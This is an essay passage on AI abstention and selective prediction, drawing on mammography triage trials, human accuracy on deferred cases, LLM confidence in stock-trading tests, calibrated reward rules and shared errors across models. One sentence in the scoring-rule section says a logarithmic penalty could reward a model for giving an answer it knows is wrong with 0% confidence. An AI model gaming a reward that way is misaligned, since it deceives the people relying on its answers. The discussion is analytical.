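Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested something close to this in a mammography trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Every routine scan from 31,301 women went through two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read the scan independently. In the other, an AI system classified low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Since both procedures covered the same women over the same period, differences between patients or years can't explain any difference in their results.

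About two-thirds of the scans needed no radiologist under the AI procedure, which reduced workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The share of women called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

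Summaries of the trial disagree about whether it showed the AI procedure to be noninferior, meaning not worse than the standard procedure by more than a set margin. Allegretto reports that it did, but a summary attached to the abstract elsewhere says it did not. The AI procedure may have met the margin for cancers detected but not for recalls.

Skipping scans can't increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detections must have come from the scans that radiologists did read. Either the AI pointed things out to them, or they looked harder at scans they knew it had not cleared. The trial doesn't provide a way to separate these effects. Even with the overall gain, the AI could also have cleared some cancers that two radiologists would have caught.

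A much larger Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, applied an AI system to scans from 2004 to 2021 and estimated how many cancers would have been missed if the 70% of scans with the lowest scores had been treated as normal. Those roughly 712,000 scans included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%), or one missed cancer in about 6,650 cleared scans.

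The cleared scans also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. Radiologists had not found these at screening either, so clearing the scans would not have caused the misses, and some of the tumours may not have been visible yet. Still, a woman with a low score can have cancer. Counting both kinds, about 0.1% of the cleared scans came from women with cancer. Because cancer is rare in screening, even clearing a random 70% of scans would have given a rate of only about 0.8%, so the share of all cancers that end up among the cleared scans is a better measure of safety.

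Other screening programmes are more cautious and keep one radiologist on the scans the AI is confident about. In Denmark's Capital Region, about 70% of scans went to a single reader, which cut the reading workload by 33.5%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, but the study compared women screened before the AI was introduced with women screened afterwards, so changes in the patients, staff or equipment may account for part of the rise. MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, avoids that problem. It sent about 90% of scans in the AI group to a single reader and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, for 44% less work, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In both studies, the AI also helped radiologists read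 the scans, so even the randomized result reflects the combined effect of that help and single reading.

An abstaining system saves more work when more of the cases are easy. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that an AI system could safely pick out half of all normal chest X-rays. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so this would save radiologists 15% of their reporting work.

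England's health service has begun using an AI system, DERM, to rule out skin cancer. DERM assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients with suspected cancer. It discharges patients whose lesions it judges benign from the urgent pathway and refers the others to a dermatologist. NICE, the body that advises the service on treatments, has allowed this for a limited period while hospitals collect more evidence. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, a health professional must also review the cases of patients with black or brown skin, because skin cancer is less common in these groups and DERM's accuracy is less certain with so few test cases. In effect, this requirement lowers DERM's coverage for these patients.

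### The people who get the remaining cases

If the remaining cases are harder, the percentage of cases removed overstates the time saved. If the scans that the AI cleared in the trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues would each have taken half as long to read as the others, removing 64% of the readings would save only about 47% of the reading time.

People also make more mistakes on hard cases, often the same mistakes the AI makes. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied an AI system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system deferred to a person on about 1% of photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred, so the deferred photographs contained about a seventh of its errors.

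The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. They chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, and varied what they told people about each one.

| Message | Accuracy of the human answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| Either message that included the AI's prediction (average) | 57.8% |

People did best when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led them to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the AI's prediction did harm because people followed it most when they were unsure. On photographs the AI had got wrong, seeing its prediction without the deferral message lowered people's accuracy to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

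Even without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI had got right and only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Weighted by how often the AI was right on deferred photographs, their accuracy was about 60%, slightly above the AI's 57.7%. The project's volunteers had been right on about 96% of photographs in general, so an engineer who assumed the same accuracy on deferred ones would have greatly overestimated the benefit of handing them to people. The people in the experiment had less practice than the volunteers, so the difficulty of the deferred photographs may not explain the whole drop. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their results about the messages would apply to other tasks.

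Later work suggests they were right to doubt it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to decide on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the system hid the predictions most likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, and the few for which it was right but withheld.

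| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may nevertheless have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. The Serengeti experiment, by contrast, had only one question about each photograph, so no other prediction could draw attention away from it.

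Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This could mean that people learn to interpret abstention, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The comparison with no AI also has a weakness, because every clinician treated the three patients without AI first, and fatigue or practice could have affected the later cases. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

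The study tested abstention under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real system must rely on its confidence scores, so it would hide many more right predictions and still show its confident errors. A wrong prediction can lower clinicians' accuracy by 12 points (second row of the table), and the drop might be larger if clinicians believed that the system showed only high-confidence predictions. Neither experiment tested this, since Bondi and colleagues showed people only deferred photographs and Jabbour and colleagues removed every error from the visible predictions.

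## How far the fund evidence applies to AI systems

Some AI systems trade, so researchers can test directly whether a model's most confident forecasts make more money than the rest. In some tests the most confident forecasts do make more, but trading costs could wipe out the gain. Outside trading, the evidence from fund managers applies less well to AI, because an AI system seldom loses anything by being overconfident and usually can't choose which cases it handles.

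### Trading models that can decline to trade

Chalkidis and Savani (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, trained classifiers to predict whether the price of a metal would rise or fall over the next half hour. They used data on gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium futures from 2011 to 2019. The classifiers could abstain, based on a threshold set by Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, and when they did, the trading strategy held no position.

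The researchers combined four kinds of classifier with four sets of inputs. Letting the classifiers abstain raised accuracy in all 16 combinations, but always by less than three percentage points. The most accurate classifier went from 53.7% to 56.5% when it answered only 38% of the time. After a trading cost of 0.3 ticks per contract (a tick is the smallest price step), seven of the 16 abstaining strategies made money, compared with two of the 16 that always traded.

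The most accurate classifier still lost money. Accuracy gives a correct call on a small price move the same weight as one on a large move, so a strategy can be right more often than not and still lose money because it is wrong on the large moves.

### Language models' confidence in stock forecasts

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, ran the closest equivalent test for language models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o overnight news about individual companies and asked whether it was good or bad for the share price. The model answered with a single letter and then stated its confidence. They simulated buying the stocks with good news, selling short those with bad news (a bet that the price will fall), and closing every position at the end of the day. All the news appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized what happened next.

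The table compares the model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to its one-letter answer. The Sharpe ratio is the return per unit of risk.

| Forecasts used | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High token probability | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low token probability | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

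Filtering by token probability helped, while filtering by stated confidence did not. But the filter removed only about 18% of the news items on average, so the result mainly shows that the least confident forecasts were worthless. A manager's best idea is a much narrower selection than the roughly 82% of items that remained.

These returns are before trading costs, and the strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day. A return of 49.6% a year is about 20 basis points per trading day. If the strategy puts a dollar into each side, opening and closing both positions takes four trades a day, so a cost of 5 basis points per trade would wipe out the profit. The strategy also did best where trading tends to be expensive, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.0 among the smaller half of companies and 2.4 among the larger half.

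Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, found no dependable gain from a confidence threshold after trading costs of 5 basis points per trade. They tested two small open models on news about large companies in the Nasdaq-100 index, setting thresholds on 2021 data and applying them to 2022 and 2023. With thresholds chosen to maximize risk-adjusted returns, 15 of 18 set-ups improved, but none by enough to rule out luck after a correction for the number of tests. The models were right about the next session's direction only 50% to 52% of the time, so there was little predictive skill for a threshold to select. Both models were released after the test period, and their training data may have included the outcomes. That would normally inflate the results, so the lack of a dependable gain is stronger evidence against the thresholds.

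Confidence was more useful for deciding how much to buy. Singh and Rezaeimanesh used past results to convert stated confidence into an estimated success rate, then sized positions by that estimate. This calibration matters because position sizes depend on the confidence figure itself as well as its rank. Across nine models, it raised the combined portfolio's risk-adjusted return by 9.2 percentage points a year compared with sizing by raw confidence. But when both versions also adjusted their positions to recent volatility, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

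Agents that manage a whole portfolio have done no better. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six language models in 91 runs across three periods in the US market, with trading costs included. The agents could hold up to ten of 56 large stocks and keep the rest of their money in cash, so they could both concentrate and abstain. No run had a significant alpha, and the agents' trades did about as well as random picks from the same sectors.

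The agents also abstained at the wrong times. In the 2020 crash, their average allocation to stocks fell from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low, and was only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say from memory how individual stocks had moved. For parts of 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. A model that remembers stock moves could look like a skilled forecaster when tested on dates covered by its training data. The best evidence that a language model forecasts stocks better when it is more confident therefore comes from one model over 15 months, before costs.

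### The cost of being confident

A manager who puts a tenth of a fund into one stock will lose a lot of money, and perhaps a job, if the stock collapses. When a chatbot states 95% confidence and is wrong, there is no penalty unless its training penalized such mistakes. In a pilot study for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal questions, some of which had no correct option. It picked an option on 60% of those, with an average stated confidence of 91%.

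Training can attach a cost to confidence. The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects to leave a model overconfident. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

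reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 100% confidence, the rewards are 1 and −1. Going from 90% to 100% therefore adds 0.01 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.19 if it is wrong, so it raises the average reward only if the chance of being right is above 95%. In general, if that chance is p, the average reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when the confidence q equals p.

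An honest model then scores p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could instead reward deliberate mistakes. With such a penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19 even if it stated 50% confidence, but it could score zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0%.

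*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as Damani and colleagues by averaging over every level of risk a user might accept. This reward is equivalent to a series of bets in which a model that states 90% buys a ticket at every price from zero to 90 cents, and each ticket pays a dollar if the answer is right. Scoring a percentage this way makes it much more like a fund manager's position, but it doesn't necessarily give the best ranking, as the experiment by Luo and colleagues showed.

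Pretraining already applies a penalty of this kind to token probabilities. It uses a logarithmic scoring rule, under which the penalty grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next word falls. This may be why GPT-4o's token probabilities improved its stock portfolio when its stated confidence didn't, although the training penalized bad predictions of text, not of share prices. The stated confidence also depended on chance. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza gave the model the same news item repeatedly, its stated confidence was about three percentage points higher when it happened to answer "A" (positive) than when it answered "B" (negative).

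Even when an AI agent takes real positions, their size may reveal little about its confidence. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on cryptocurrency trading agents that their own company runs. In one group of agents, leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) depended mainly on a risk setting chosen by the user. Median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets. A researcher who inferred these agents' confidence from their positions, as the best-ideas study did for fund managers, would partly be measuring the users' appetite for risk.

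The fund result is therefore a poor guide to the percentages that chatbots state. It is a better guide to scores from systems whose training penalized wrong scores, provided that training covered the same kind of judgement.

### Mistakes that many users share

The best-ideas portfolio pooled picks from hundreds of managers. The share of best ideas that belonged to only one manager fell from 90% in 1983 to 65% in 2018, according to *Best Ideas*, but many mistakes could still cancel out. If 100 unrelated stocks each have a stock-specific volatility of 37% a year, an equal-weighted portfolio of them has a stock-specific volatility of only 3.7%. If the stocks' movements instead have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the portfolio's volatility is about 20%, and adding more stocks hardly lowers it.

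When thousands of people use one model, they get much less of this protection, because they can all receive the same wrong answer. Barton and colleagues recorded 3,454 active accounts in which the same Qwen model traded with the owners' money. On one day, 1,544 of these accounts bought the same token within an hour, despite having different owners and instructions.

Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. When two models both get a question wrong and choose at random among three wrong options, they will choose the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher agreement between some models. In the most extreme pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended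 to share more of their errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A rule that abstained when models disagreed would also miss many of these shared errors.

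AI models are sometimes confident in the errors they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, their average confidence was about 85% and 78%, respectively. This evidence is tentative because the comparison covers only 46 questions and about a dozen shared errors.

Language models share a bias in stock forecasts too. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 each predicted a gain about 70% of the time, but only 51% of the actual returns were positive. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

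This makes the fund result a worse guide to AI. The closest AI equivalent would be a service that takes one top pick from each of many systems whose errors are largely unrelated, and nobody has shown that today's language models differ enough to meet that condition.

### A small edge or a low error rate

An investor can profit from picks that are wrong nearly half the time, as long as the gains outweigh the losses. In another test by Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, GPT-4o classified 100,000 news items published during trading hours. Its verdict matched the direction of the stock's return that day 64.7% of the time in the most confident fifth of cases and 51% in the least confident fifth. (The day's return includes any move before the news appeared, so this tests how well the model reads news more than how well it forecasts.)

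If a right call gains one unit and a wrong one loses one, acting on the most confident fifth of calls gains an average of 0.29 units per call. If a wrong call loses five units, as it easily could in medicine, the same accuracy loses an average of 1.12 units per call. The calls break even when a wrong one loses about 1.8 times what a right one gains. The fund studies measure average returns, so they can't show that selecting calls by confidence meets a strict error target.

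The fund results may make confidence look less useful than it is elsewhere, because unpredictable events dominate a stock's monthly return and ranking predictions by confidence cannot remove them. A photograph usually has a definite subject, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier kept its error rate below 1% while answering most cases. The fund results are therefore a worse guide to AI where every accepted output must be right, and they could lead us to greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of errors. They are a better guide when a user needs only a better average result, such as when choosing which of a thousand candidate designs to test first if each failed test costs little.

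### Choosing the cases

Fund managers abstain on most stocks before anyone ranks their holdings. *Best Ideas* notes that many of them consider only large companies or a single sector, and nobody expects them to have an opinion on the rest. The news items that GPT-4o classified concerned 5,142 companies. A manager who holds 160 stocks from a market of that size has passed over 97% of it, and the manager's best idea is one stock in about 5,000. An AI system that selective would be useless to a hospital because it would read only one scan in 5,000.

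An AI system must usually handle whatever its users send, including cases unlike any in its training data. Even trading agents often depend on someone else's choice of cases. Barton and colleagues' later agents saw a list of nine assets with large price moves or high trading volume. The listed assets accounted for 46.5% of the positions the agents opened, about five times what random choice would give. Assets just below the cut-off for the list had behaved much like those just above it, but the agents chose them far less often.

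This makes the fund result a better guide to AI systems with a narrow job than to general-purpose assistants. The closest equivalent to a manager's specialism is deciding in advance which subjects a system may handle, then applying a confidence threshold within them. Funds that concentrate on a few industries have had better results, which offers some support for this approach. However, a manager can also learn more about a stock before buying it, while many AI systems have to answer from what they are given.

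AI has one advantage over a concentrated fund, because raising the confidence threshold on a finished model does not change its answers or scores, whereas a manager told to own only a few favourites may start to choose them differently. The best-ideas study ranked stocks that managers already held, so it is a closer parallel to selective classification than the record of concentrated funds is. This does not hold if developers retrain the model to abstain, since retraining can change its answers as well as its confidence.
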